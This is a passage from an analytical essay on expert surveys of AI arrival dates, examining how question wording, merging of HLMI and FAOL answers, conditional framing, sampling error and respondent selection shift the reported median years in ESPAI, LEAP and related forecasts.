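The 50% year is 26 years later in the last row than in the first, and nearly all of that difference comes from merging the two questions. When Adamczewski applied his median and flexible curves to HLMI and FAOL separately, their 50% years stayed very close to the original ones. The published points also support this conclusion, since averaging the first two rows with equal weight, using the original method, gives a 50% year somewhere in the 2070s.

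The 20% and 80% years moved for different reasons. He gives no breakdown for them, but the published points allow a rough one. Averaging the two original curves would put the 20% year at about 2036, so merging explains around 5 of the 17 years between 2031 and 2048. Most of the rest comes from using the median. Merging alone would move the 80% year later than 2110, because by 2110 the original HLMI curve is at 80% and the FAOL curve is at 50%, which average to 65%. The shift from 2110 to 2103 must therefore come from using the median, perhaps with a small contribution from the new curves.

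The choice between mean and median greatly affects the estimated chances of early or late arrival but has little effect on the 50% year.

He argues that the two definitions describe nearly the same event and so their answers should be merged, even though respondents gave much later dates for FAOL. He also doubts that publishing two results protects readers from a misleading headline, since people will repeat whichever one they prefer. He checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six mentioned only HLMI and one mentioned both. He therefore pooled both sets of answers and resampled the smaller FAOL group so that each question had equal weight.

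The drawback is that 2073 isn't a forecast for either question. It gives equal weight to answers about tasks and answers about occupations, and different weights would give a different year. Adamczewski accepts that a purist might call expert opinion undefined or unstable when wording changes it so much. He replies that the original team already pools respondents who named dates with respondents who gave probabilities, and those two groups also differ. His point about consistency is fair, but it doesn't justify equal weights. The HLMI forecast is still the one to use for someone who wants to know about HLMI as ESPAI defines it.

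### Reporting more than one year

Adamczewski advises that a short summary of the survey give two points from the combined forecast, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, instead of only the year in which the chance reaches 50%. For readers who want no probabilities, he would say that full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103.

A fuller summary also gives the range of opinion. The chart shows the middle half of respondents, leaving out the lowest and highest quarters. For automation by 2048, their answers ran from 1% to 60%, and for 2103, from 25% to 100%. A wider band, such as the middle 80%, would cover so much of the chart that it would tell readers little.

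The two-point summary is clearly better than a single year, and it works whichever method produced the forecast. For the original HLMI forecast, it would be a 20% chance by 2031, only eight years after the survey, and an 80% chance by 2110.

His shortest version is less helpful. The period from 2048 to 2103 holds 60% of the probability, but readers can't tell from "most likely" that another 20% falls before 2048. Someone planning for early arrival needs that 20% figure more than any other number in the summary.

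### Did the method change in the latest round?

A change of method between survey rounds could look like a change in experts' opinions. In *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts recommended the new analysis and its open-source code, and Adamczewski wrote that the group planned to use the code for later surveys. But the code can also run the original method, so using it wouldn't necessarily mean switching to the median.

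Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the news report on the December 2024 round, gives separate 50% years of 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL, so at least those two figures don't come from merging the questions. The article doesn't explain how the team fitted or combined the curves. Katja Grace of AI Impacts wrote in October 2025 that the surveys were all very similar, but she was describing them in general, not the fitting or combining. It is unconfirmed whether the team kept the gamma curve and the mean.

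The method of combining answers probably doesn't matter much for the move from 2047 to 2042. Both are 50% years for HLMI alone, and in the 2023 data that year hardly depended on the method. Changes in code and data cleaning can still make small differences. Portfolio gives the 2022 result as 2059, while *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives 2060, because the team had made small changes to its code and cleaned the data better. Comparing the 10% or 20% years of the two rounds would be riskier, because a switch from the mean to the median could move those years later even if no researcher had changed her mind.

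## How far does the wording of the question move the median?

The 50% year for HLMI depends far more on the wording of the question than on how the answers are combined. It hardly moved when Adamczewski combined the 2023 answers differently. But researchers who gave probabilities for set dates reached 50% about 17 years later than those who gave dates for set probabilities. When the question was about all occupations instead of all tasks, the 50% year was 69 years later. A gap of five or ten years between two surveys with different questions could therefore come entirely from the wording.

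### Naming a date or naming a probability

ESPAI's timing questions come in two versions. AI Impacts calls the version that asks for dates the fixed-probabilities framing and the version that asks for probabilities the fixed-years framing. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, get one framing for the whole survey, and the rest get the other.

A forecaster with a settled timeline distribution would give matching answers to both framings. If Ruth says a 50% chance is 14 years away, she would also put the chance within 14 years at 50%. Because respondents were split at random, the two halves should hold roughly the same opinions. Each half had more than 800 people for the HLMI question, so the random split can't explain a large difference between them.

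In 2023 the two halves differed by a factor of about two.

| Framing | Median answers about HLMI |
|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 years, 90% in 50 years |
| Fixed years | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 years, 50% within 40 years |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* fits curves to the answers and reports that the two framings put a 50% chance 17 and 34 years away, in 2040 and 2057. The published year of 2047 lies between them because the team gives the framings equal weight. The team says it doesn't know which is more accurate.

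The wording also changes the near-term probability. A lognormal curve through the first group's answers of 5 and 20 years gives a 26% chance of HLMI within ten years, while the second group's median answer for ten years was 10%.

Other milestones show the same pattern. Adamczewski's charts of the raw answers show that about 85% of the people who named dates for the automation of retail sales jobs expected a 50% chance by 2043 or earlier. Among the people who gave probabilities, the median chance by 2043 was 50%. For FAOL, the people who named dates gave a median of 40 years for a 10% chance and 70 years for a 50% chance, while those who gave probabilities gave a median chance of 10% within 50 years. The fixed-years framing also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022.

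The cause is unclear, but the numbers in the question may work as hints. Someone who sees 10, 20 and 40 years may assume these dates are sensible, and give a low probability at ten years to leave room for higher ones. The version that lists 10%, 50% and 90% gives no hint about dates. AI Impacts could test this by showing different respondents different sets of years. If the probability given for 20 years depended on whether the last date was 40 or 100, the hints would be affecting the answers.

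The other possible explanation is that asking for dates takes arrival for granted. To say when the chance reaches 90%, a respondent has to accept that it will reach 90% at some point. Someone who doubts this can enter an enormous number, as some did, but the fixed-years framing lets them answer 0% for all three years. This probably explains part of the gap at late dates. It explains less of the gap at early dates, where the wait for a 10% chance had already doubled from 5 years to 10.

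The survey's authors take these effects as a sign that even the combined answer to any one question may be a poor guide to the truth. They also cite a more extreme case, in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those shown example odds for rare events gave estimates nearly a million times lower than those asked another version of the question. The authors think AI researchers' quantitative training may protect them from shifts that large, but a factor of two in the wait for HLMI is still a large effect for a change that shouldn't matter.

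### Tasks or occupations

HLMI covers every task, while FAOL covers every occupation. Both definitions exclude anything where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

In all four surveys, researchers put FAOL much later than HLMI, although the two dates should nearly coincide. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. If that is right, FAOL should be at least as likely as HLMI by any given date. FAOL could reasonably come first, because some tasks might not belong to any occupation. The figures for December 2024 come from Portfolio.

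| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Gap | Wait for FAOL divided by wait for HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

The gap in years between the expected waits for HLMI and FAOL has narrowed since 2022, but only because both waits have become shorter. The ratio of the FAOL wait to the HLMI wait has grown in every round, and researchers in the latest survey expected FAOL to take about four times as long as HLMI.

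It's hard to see what a job could involve beyond its tasks that would take another 69 years to automate. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* calls the relationship between tasks and occupations debatable, and a job may be more than the sum of its tasks. A surgeon, for example, has to decide what to do next as well as carry out each step, but deciding what to do next is also a task.

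The questions also differ in ways unrelated to their definitions. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. Before the FAOL question, which asks about all occupations, respondents predict when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable and predict that date too.

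The authors write that they don't know what causes the gap, and Portfolio reports that the cause was still unclear to them in the latest round. The preprint lists four possible causes: fear of disruption, the effect of thinking through specific jobs, a tendency to include physical work when thinking about occupations but not tasks, and a misreading of FAOL as requiring adoption.

Fear of disruption can't explain much of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. In the 2023 results, respondents gave HLMI a 20% chance of arriving by 2031, but FAOL only a 10% chance by 2037. For fear of disruption to explain even that difference, they would have to think that a disruption was more likely than not to hold AI back within 14 years.

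The effect of the earlier questions is more believable. Someone who has just picked the hardest job to automate has a specific obstacle in mind when she forecasts FAOL, while a respondent who reads "every task" may be picturing typical tasks rather than the hardest ones. If so, the FAOL group may have read the question more carefully, and its later date deserves more weight than it usually gets. AI Impacts could check this by asking some respondents about FAOL without first asking about particular jobs.

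The evidence for the physical-work explanation is mixed. When respondents named an occupation likely to be among the last, 91 answers fell under computing and mathematics, 77 under science, 56 under healthcare practitioners and technicians, and 49 under management. Some healthcare jobs involve difficult manual work, but if physical work were the main obstacle, manual trades would probably be near the top of the list.

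Even specialists have misread the FAOL question. It tells respondents to ignore adoption, but Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Survey respondents, who have far less time to study the wording, could easily make the same mistake. Those who did would give later dates, because it would take much longer for every occupation to adopt AI than for the technology to arrive.

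The 2023 survey also produced a third, less direct estimate. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If each area kept progressing at the rate these answers imply, the median time to human level would be 19 years. This is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for FAOL, but it doesn't show which is right. The estimate covers single areas of AI, which should reach human level sooner than AI as a whole, and it ignores any acceleration, which would shorten the wait.

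Adamczewski found that most papers citing a date from the 2023 survey give only the HLMI date, so readers don't learn from them that the same survey also produced a median of 2116.

### A date that assumes AGI arrives

LEAP's 50% year of 2050 also depends on the question's wording, which includes a condition. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked its panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. It then asked them to assume that this would happen and to forecast the year.

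The definition requires a commercially available AI system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional from 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A footnote in the institute's post words the definition differently, as the first year a commercial system beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The footnote sets a higher standard of performance but no limit on cost.

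Multiplying the conditional probabilities by the experts' 80% chance of agreement before 2100 removes the assumption.

| By the year | Chance, assuming agreement before 2100 | Chance without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

In the last column, 50% lies halfway between the values for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is about 2057. The condition makes the published median about seven years earlier.

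The size of this effect depends on the probability that the condition holds. If the experts had given a 50% chance of agreement before 2100, their conditional median could still have been 2050, but their unconditional median would have been 2100. A conditional median means little without this probability, which news reports leave out when they mention only 2050.

The 2057 figure is approximate, because the product of two medians isn't always the median of the products. An example with three invented experts shows how the two can differ.

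| Expert | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, assuming arrival before 2100 | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Third | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 50% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the true median chance by 2050 is 50%. Multiplying medians is exact when the experts rank in the same order on both questions, so that whoever is most confident of arrival before 2100 also expects it soonest. Real experts probably come fairly close to this, since the same beliefs about AI progress affect both answers. The institute could get the exact figure by multiplying each expert's two answers and then taking the median of the results.

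LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, allows failure on a tenth of the tasks in each job and accepts a cost of up to five times that of human labour, all of which make it easier to meet than HLMI. It is harder to meet in that someone has to be selling the system. On balance, these differences should give LEAP's AGI an earlier date than HLMI, yet the panel's 2050 is later than the 2042 from ESPAI's latest round, and removing the condition widens the gap. The differences in definition probably don't explain why LEAP's date is later, and may even hide part of the disagreement between the two groups.

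### Predicting what other people will say

LEAP's AGI question is about the panel's opinion, which may not change on the day a system meets the definition. Panelists could take a year or two to be convinced, or an impressive system that falls slightly short could convince a majority. The institute needs some way to decide later whose forecasts were right, and it uses the panel as judge because AGI has no agreed test.

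Another LEAP question shows how easily readers can misunderstand this approach. In 2025 the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI can write prize-worthy novels, do years of research in days or weeks and develop new cancer cures on its own. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched reality. The average prediction for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute presented in its announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

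*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a forum post from November 2025, objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Suppose one panelist is certain that 2030 will be a borderline case in which 23% of the panel chooses "rapid". Another thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone chooses "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody does. Both can answer 23%, because that is the average share the second panelist expects. But the first sees no chance that a majority will choose "rapid", while the second sees a 23% chance. If the second panelist gives the most likely share instead of the average, he answers 0%.

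One of the report's authors replied in the comments, speaking for himself, not the institute. He said the method was an established way to reward accuracy on questions without an objective answer, and that the results could be read as the probability that reality best matches each scenario. This reading works if the panel is nearly unanimous in 2030 and panelists give averages. Neither is certain, and the scenarios combine so many capabilities that a split vote seems likely.

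The institute later corrected its report and announcement, which now state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that the rapid scenario is the closest match. The post credits another forum user, titotal, with helping to persuade the institute. The data did not change, but the correction means the 23% shouldn't appear next to real probabilities from other surveys.

Another objection in the post concerned the choice of scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI handles about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and panelists had no option for little or no progress. Seeing such a high minimum could push their expectations up. The report's author answered that "best matching" covers slower outcomes too, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The institute would need to ask a second version of the question,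 with different scenarios, to find out whether the scenarios moved the answers.

The AGI question avoids confusing votes with probabilities. Panelists give the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, so an answer of 80% is a probability, though one about the panel's verdict.

### When some people think AGI already exists

All these questions assume that AGI is still in the future. That became harder to take for granted in September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them defined AGI.

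A few weeks later, the online publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and 22.3% said AGI already existed. Another 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, while 3.9% thought it impossible. These figures come from a Romanian news report, Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. This definition is much easier to meet than HLMI, which requires every task, or LEAP's definition, which covers every non-physical occupation.

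Respondents can interpret "a wide range" differently, so two researchers could agree completely about what GPT-6 Astra can do and still disagree about whether it counts as AGI. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French report on the poll, also takes the answers as a sign of disagreement about the definition. Another result suggests that respondents found the questions hard to apply. While 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 19.4% said that current methods are enough to reach it. At least three people must therefore have said that AGI exists without saying that current methods are enough to build it.

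The median also depends on how the 23 "already exists" answers are treated. If they count as a wait of zero, and everyone who named no date in the first five years counts as later, the median is about two and a half years away. Leaving out the "already exists" answers, as a survey that asks only about the future might do, moves it nearly two years later, to a little over four years away. Either way, it is the median of single-date answers, because respondents chose a period and didn't give a probability for each date.

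The poll is weak evidence about AI researchers in general. Playtech gives no response rate and doesn't explain how Cybernews found the participants. They qualified by contributing to research papers, including ones that hadn't been peer reviewed. People with strong views about AGI may have been more willing to take part. Even if the 103 were a random sample, the true share who think AGI exists could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 31%.

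## Is a gap of a few years between two expert groups meaningful?

LEAP's experts gave 2050 as their median year for AGI, and its superforecasters gave 2047. Both groups gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups the same question between 20 April and 11 May 2026, so differences in wording or timing can't explain the three-year gap.

People who call the gap between superforecasters and experts meaningful may mean that it is too large to be an accident of who joined the panel, that the two groups hold noticeably different views about AI, or that AGI will probably come sooner than the experts think. The gap is weak evidence for any of these claims, mainly because chance alone would often produce one this large.

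### How far chance can move a median

If the institute picked n experts at random from a large pool whose median answer is m, each expert had a 50% chance of naming a year before m. The number who did so then behaves like the number of heads in n coin tosses. Their share typically differs from 50% by 1/(2√n), which is 3 percentage points for 277 experts.

Turning that error into years requires f(m), the share of answers per year around the median. If 2% of the pool names each year around 2050, an error of 3 percentage points moves the sample's median by a year and a half. In general, the standard error of a median, meaning its typical error from chance, is

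SE ≈ 1 / (2 · f(m) · √n)

The institute's post on the spring survey gives neither the size of each group nor the spread of their answers, so the calculation uses the group sizes from LEAP's second wave, 277 experts and 58 superforecasters, and an assumed spread. Let the log-disagreement d be the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the experts' median waits. It measures how much experts differ from one another, whereas the log-spread s measures how unsure one forecaster is. A d of 0.8 would put the middle half of the experts' median years between 2040 and 2067.

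If the waits are lognormal and m is now the median wait, f(m) equals 1/(m·d·√(2π)), and the formula becomes

SE ≈ 1.25 · m · d / √n

The standard error of the median is 1.4 years for the experts, whose median wait is 24 years, and 2.8 years for the superforecasters, a much smaller group with a median wait of 21 years. The standard error of the gap is the square root of 1.4² + 2.8², or 3.1 years.

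The gap is therefore about one standard error. Even if the two pools had the same median, samples of this size would differ by three years or more about a third of the time. A 95% interval for the true difference puts the superforecasters' median anywhere from nine years earlier to three years later than the other pool's.

Other reasonable stand-ins lead to the same conclusion. ESPAI's 2023 median for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, and Adamczewski reports 15th and 85th percentiles of 7 and 50 years, which imply a d of about 0.95. The 59 people who answered the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* in February 2026 agreed much more closely, with a d of about 0.5. In LEAP, 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first wave and the spring one, so the two groups together had at least that many members.

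| Assumptions | Standard error of the gap | Three-year gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 277 experts, 58 superforecasters, d = 0.8 | 3.1 years | 1.0 |
| The same groups, d = 0.95 | 3.7 years | 0.8 |
| The same groups, d = 0.5 | 2.0 years | 1.5 |
| 264 people in the same proportions, d = 0.8 | 3.5 years | 0.9 |

Researchers usually want a difference of about two standard errors before they rule out chance. With the Wave 2 group sizes, the gap would meet that standard only if d were below 0.4. Half of all experts would then have to name a year between 2044 and 2057, which would be unusually close agreement for this subject.

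The formula also assumes that answers vary smoothly, but people tend to give round years. If many experts answered 2050, their median would be 2050 in almost any sample, and some of the gap between the groups could come from rounding. The institute could settle this by publishing the individual answers.

With about 450 people in each group, a three-year gap would reach two standard errors, but it would still be small. With d at 0.8, a randomly chosen superforecaster would have an earlier median year than a randomly chosen expert only about 55% of the time, however many people took part.

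Another question in the same survey produced a shorter gap that is much harder to attribute to chance. The institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, as measured by the research organisation METR. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters and 2030 among experts. The experts' wait was about twice as long as the superforecasters', but only 14% longer for AGI. If d is again 0.8, the METR gap is nearly five standard errors. Rounding to whole years may exaggerate the gap, but it would still exceed two standard errors if the unrounded medians were the end of 2028 and the start of 2030.

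### Sampling error and the range of opinion

Survey teams often calculate sampling error with a bootstrap instead of a formula. They draw a new sample of the same size from the people who answered, allowing repeats, and recalculate the result. They repeat this many times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. ESPAI's charts have shown such an interval around the combined forecast.

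Adamczewski warns that the confidence interval is radically different from the range within which most experts' forecasts fall, though a casual reader could easily confuse the two. His merged forecast gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, and the middle half of respondents gave chances from 1% to 60%. If about 1,700 people answered, the standard-error formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 17% to 23%. Four times as many respondents would halve that interval but hardly change the range of opinion.

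He adds that some of the range comes from merging questions with different wording, so the range overstates how far researchers would differ on a single question. Even with one wording, they differ a great deal. Among researchers who estimated the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the middle half of answers ran from 30% to 90%.

Each respondent is also unsure, so people with distant medians can still give substantial probability to many of the same years. In 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, a sceptic of short timelines, each gave a distribution for when AI could replace 99% of the jobs that were fully remote at the time. Their medians were far apart, but the three distributions overlapped a good deal and had the same lopsided shape, stretched over different lengths of time.

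The lognormal model gives a sense of how much overlap to expect. Two forecasters with the same log-spread s and median waits of m₁ and m₂ share this fraction of their probability:

2Φ(−|ln(m₁/m₂)| / 2s)

If s is 1.2, forecasters with medians 4 and 20 years away share half of their probability. With medians of 21 and 24 years and an s of 0.8, which fits LEAP's experts, they share 93%. The date of AGI's arrival would then be weak evidence of which forecast was better. If AGI came in 2036, for example, that year's probability would have been only about 1.2 times as high on the superforecasters' curve as on the experts' curve.

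### When a gap reflects a difference in belief

Comparing two groups' medians is much safer when both groups answered the same question than when they answered surveys with different definitions. If a phrase in the shared question leads everyone to name a date five years too late, both medians move by five years and the gap stays the same. But the phrase may not affect both groups equally when one consists of AI specialists and the other mostly of people who forecast geopolitics.

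The institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is an example with a larger gap. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in various risks made forecasts, debated in teams and tried to persuade one another. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, collected their answers about AI timelines. The last row of the table comes from a follow-up survey, and the numbers in brackets are the numbers of respondents.

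| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Will the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirm by 2050 that AGI exists? | 20.5% (27–32) | 45.5% (12–15) |
| 50% year for one AI system that passes four tests, including a two-hour Turing test | 2060 (32–34) | 2046 (23–24) |
| Will cheap AI fully substitute for human labour, or change the world as profoundly, by 2070? | 13% (78) | 25% (59) |

The expert groups in the first two rows were very small. With 13 experts, an interval with at least a 95% chance of containing the true median runs from the third-lowest answer to the third-highest, which covers most of the group. If the tournament's forecasters disagreed as much as ESPAI's researchers did about HLMI within 20 years, the 25-point gap in the first row is only about 1.8 standard errors. The 14-year gap in the second row is about 1.7 standard errors, using a d of 0.8.

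Hadshar also gives a "90% confidence interval" for each date, 2035 to 2120 for superforecasters and 2029 to 2097 for experts. Each range runs from the year by which forecasters saw a 5% chance of arrival to the year by which they saw a 95% chance. The ranges therefore describe how unsure the forecasters were and don't depend on sample size.

The main evidence that the two groups hold different beliefs is that their answers differed consistently. The follow-up survey's change in wording led both groups to give much lower probabilities than they had for Bostrom's verdict, even though the deadline was 20 years later, but the experts' figure was again about twice the superforecasters'. Hadshar reports that superforecasters gave lower estimates than experts on most of the tournament's questions, and that the groups disagreed most about AI. Some of the same people answered all three questions in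 the table, so the rows aren't independent tests, but together they make chance an unlikely explanation.

The organisers hoped that debate and cash prizes would bring the two groups' risk forecasts together, but according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, this didn't happen. If the groups had differed only because one lacked some fact, four months of argument should have brought them closer.

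Much less evidence supports the spring 2026 gap, which runs in the opposite direction from most of the institute's earlier results. *Introducing LEAP*, published when the institute launched the panel, reported that experts and superforecasters seldom differed, and that experts tended to expect more progress when they did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the same tendency in the panel's fourth wave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years of progress in two years. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters.

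Other answers from the spring survey are mixed on whether superforecasters generally expect faster progress than experts. The superforecasters' medians were earlier on both AGI and the METR question, but one doesn't fully confirm the other, because a sample with unusually many superforecasters who expect fast progress would make both early. The two groups gave almost the same forecast for METR's measure at the end of 2026, at 3.5 and 3.4 hours. On a ten-level scale of AI's likely impact by 2040, the superforecasters who had also taken part in the first wave averaged 7.89, slightly below the experts' 8.06.

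A gap between two different surveys has to be much larger to be meaningful. In January 2023, Samotsvety, a team of experienced forecasters, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030 and 63% by 2050. A few months earlier, the tournament's superforecasters had given 1% and 20.5%, for a different definition. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* thought the two sets of forecasts were hard to compare directly, but that the difference was large enough to suggest a large disagreement. This seems right, since a thirtyfold difference in the chance by 2030 would otherwise have to come from the definitions. These two groups of skilled forecasters were further apart than the tournament's superforecasters and experts were, so the label "superforecaster" isn't a good guide to what someone thinks about AGI.

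### Who takes part

Asking everyone the same question doesn't correct for how people came to be in each group. The respondents in the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* were attending a summit on existential risk. Their median year was 2033, the middle half of their answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and no answer was later than 2045. Their median is 17 years earlier than the LEAP experts' median, and its standard error is about 0.6 years, so chance can't explain the gap.

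The different definitions don't explain the gap well either. The summit's AGI had to be able to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, including physical jobs, and several respondents said this made their dates later. But the summit's AGI only had to be feasible, while LEAP's has to be on sale.

The gap most likely reflects a real difference in belief, but those beliefs also influenced who attended. The forum user titotal pointed out that someone who thinks AGI is far away has less reason to make a career in AI safety. Another commenter complained that the organisers invited people partly for their views and gave them memos arguing for certain priorities. One of the organisers agreed that they had selected for concern about existential risk, but thought many attendees had answered before reading the memos.

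Selection of this kind can shift a survey median considerably. If people's median waits are lognormal and the chance of taking part is proportional to (wait)^(−a), the participants' waits are also lognormal with the same d, but their median is the population median multiplied by e^(−a·d²). If participation halves whenever the expected wait doubles, a is 1. With d at 0.8, a population median of 24 years then gives a survey median of less than 13 years. Surveying more people selected in this way would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 24 years.

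Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers forecasts from 421 people whom the website AI Digest recruited, mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. ESPAI surveyed researchers at about the same time, using nearly the same definition, and their combined answers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. Some of this 12-year gap may come from how the two teams asked the question and combined the answers, but people who follow a newsletter about AI progress are probably also more likely to expect HLMI soon.

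ESPAI doesn't recruit volunteers in this way, but most of the researchers it contacts don't reply. For the December 2024 round, the team emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, according to Portfolio. Even a slight link between researchers' forecasts and their willingness to reply could shift the median. Suppose 11% of researchers who expect HLMI in 10 years reply, 10% of those who expect it in 20 and 9% of those who expect it in 40. With ESPAI's log-disagreement of 0.95, a true median of 20 years would then appear as about 17.4. That error is about three times the standard error of the 2023 median for the researchers who named dates.

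Nobody knows whether researchers' opinions are linked to whether they respond. AI Impacts found that most groups of researchers it could identify responded at similar rates in 2023, but it couldn't compare the opinions of people who answered with those of people who didn't. Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. AI Impacts argues that its method is stronger than usual, and compares it with another survey of AI researchers that had 53% more respondents but a response rate of only 4%. The extra respondents in that survey do little to make up for the lower response rate.

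ESPAI probably also includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies. According to the report on its latest round, these companies now publish less at the venues where ESPAI finds respondents. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies and universities and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth. Including more company researchers would therefore probably make the median earlier.

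The number of experts who know about unreleased systems limits how much their absence can shift a survey's median. If they were a tenth of the field, the survey missed every one, and all of them expected HLMI before the median date, including them would shorten a 20-year median to about 17.5 years. Losing their knowledge of unreleased systems is more serious, but the median would barely reflect that knowledge even if they all took part, because it counts every respondent equally.

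Of the 277 experts in LEAP's second wave, 97 worked at think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry. The institute found no systematic differences between these professions when it launched the panel, so a different mix of professions would probably have changed the result only slightly. But in every profession, people who already take AI seriously may be more willing to answer monthly questions about it.

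### Does the gap help predict when AGI will arrive?

Even when two groups really do disagree, the gap between them helps predict the date only if there is some reason to trust one group more. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. On those questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

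Domain experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI. The institute compared the probabilities each group had given to the results AI systems later achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given these outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. For each outcome, the experts' probability was between about two and four times as high. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by around 65 to 1. But rapid improvement in language models helped produce all four, so together they may provide little more evidence than one outcome would.

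The experts may also expect fast progress in whatever they study. They overestimated progress in green technology by more than the superforecasters did. For instance, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the experts' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50. That tendency would have made the experts' forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. The AI results are still a reason to give specialists some extra weight on AI questions. In spring 2026, that would mean leaning slightly towards the later of LEAP's two dates.

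So far, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions hasn't shown whose long-term views to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between the tournament participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. Similarly, Epoch AI found that the AI Digest forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted AI's progress in 2025 about as well as those who expected it later.

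Forecasters also learn from the same sources, so a large group provides less evidence about the date than its size suggests. The superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament cited Metaculus, Cotra's estimates and ESPAI's results in their written reasons. FutureSearch, which tracks the timelines of well-known forecasters, noted that everyone who changed their AGI date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. They may have been right, but they were probably reacting to much the same news.

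If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ, the average of n forecasts is only as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of just 0.05, 277 experts are worth about 19 independent forecasters and 58 superforecasters are worth about 15. The formula is for averages, but shared errors affect medians in much the same way. They don't affect the earlier calculation of sampling error, because that concerns what experts believe, even if they took their beliefs from Metaculus.

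The small gap between 2047 and 2050 is weak evidence that AGI will arrive near either year, because two groups that read the same surveys and watch the same benchmarks would tend to give similar dates even if both were decades off.

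## What does the probability on the next few years tell us?

A median year in the 2040s doesn't show how likely AGI is in the next few years, so some survey teams also publish a near-term estimate. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the researchers in ESPAI's 2023 round gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, four years after they answered.

This 10% may not be a typical AI researcher's view, because it is a mean, and a small mean can come mostly from a confident minority. If 85 out of 100 researchers gave HLMI a 2% chance and the other 15 gave it 55%, the mean would be about 10%, although nobody had given an answer close to that.

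### Whose 10%?

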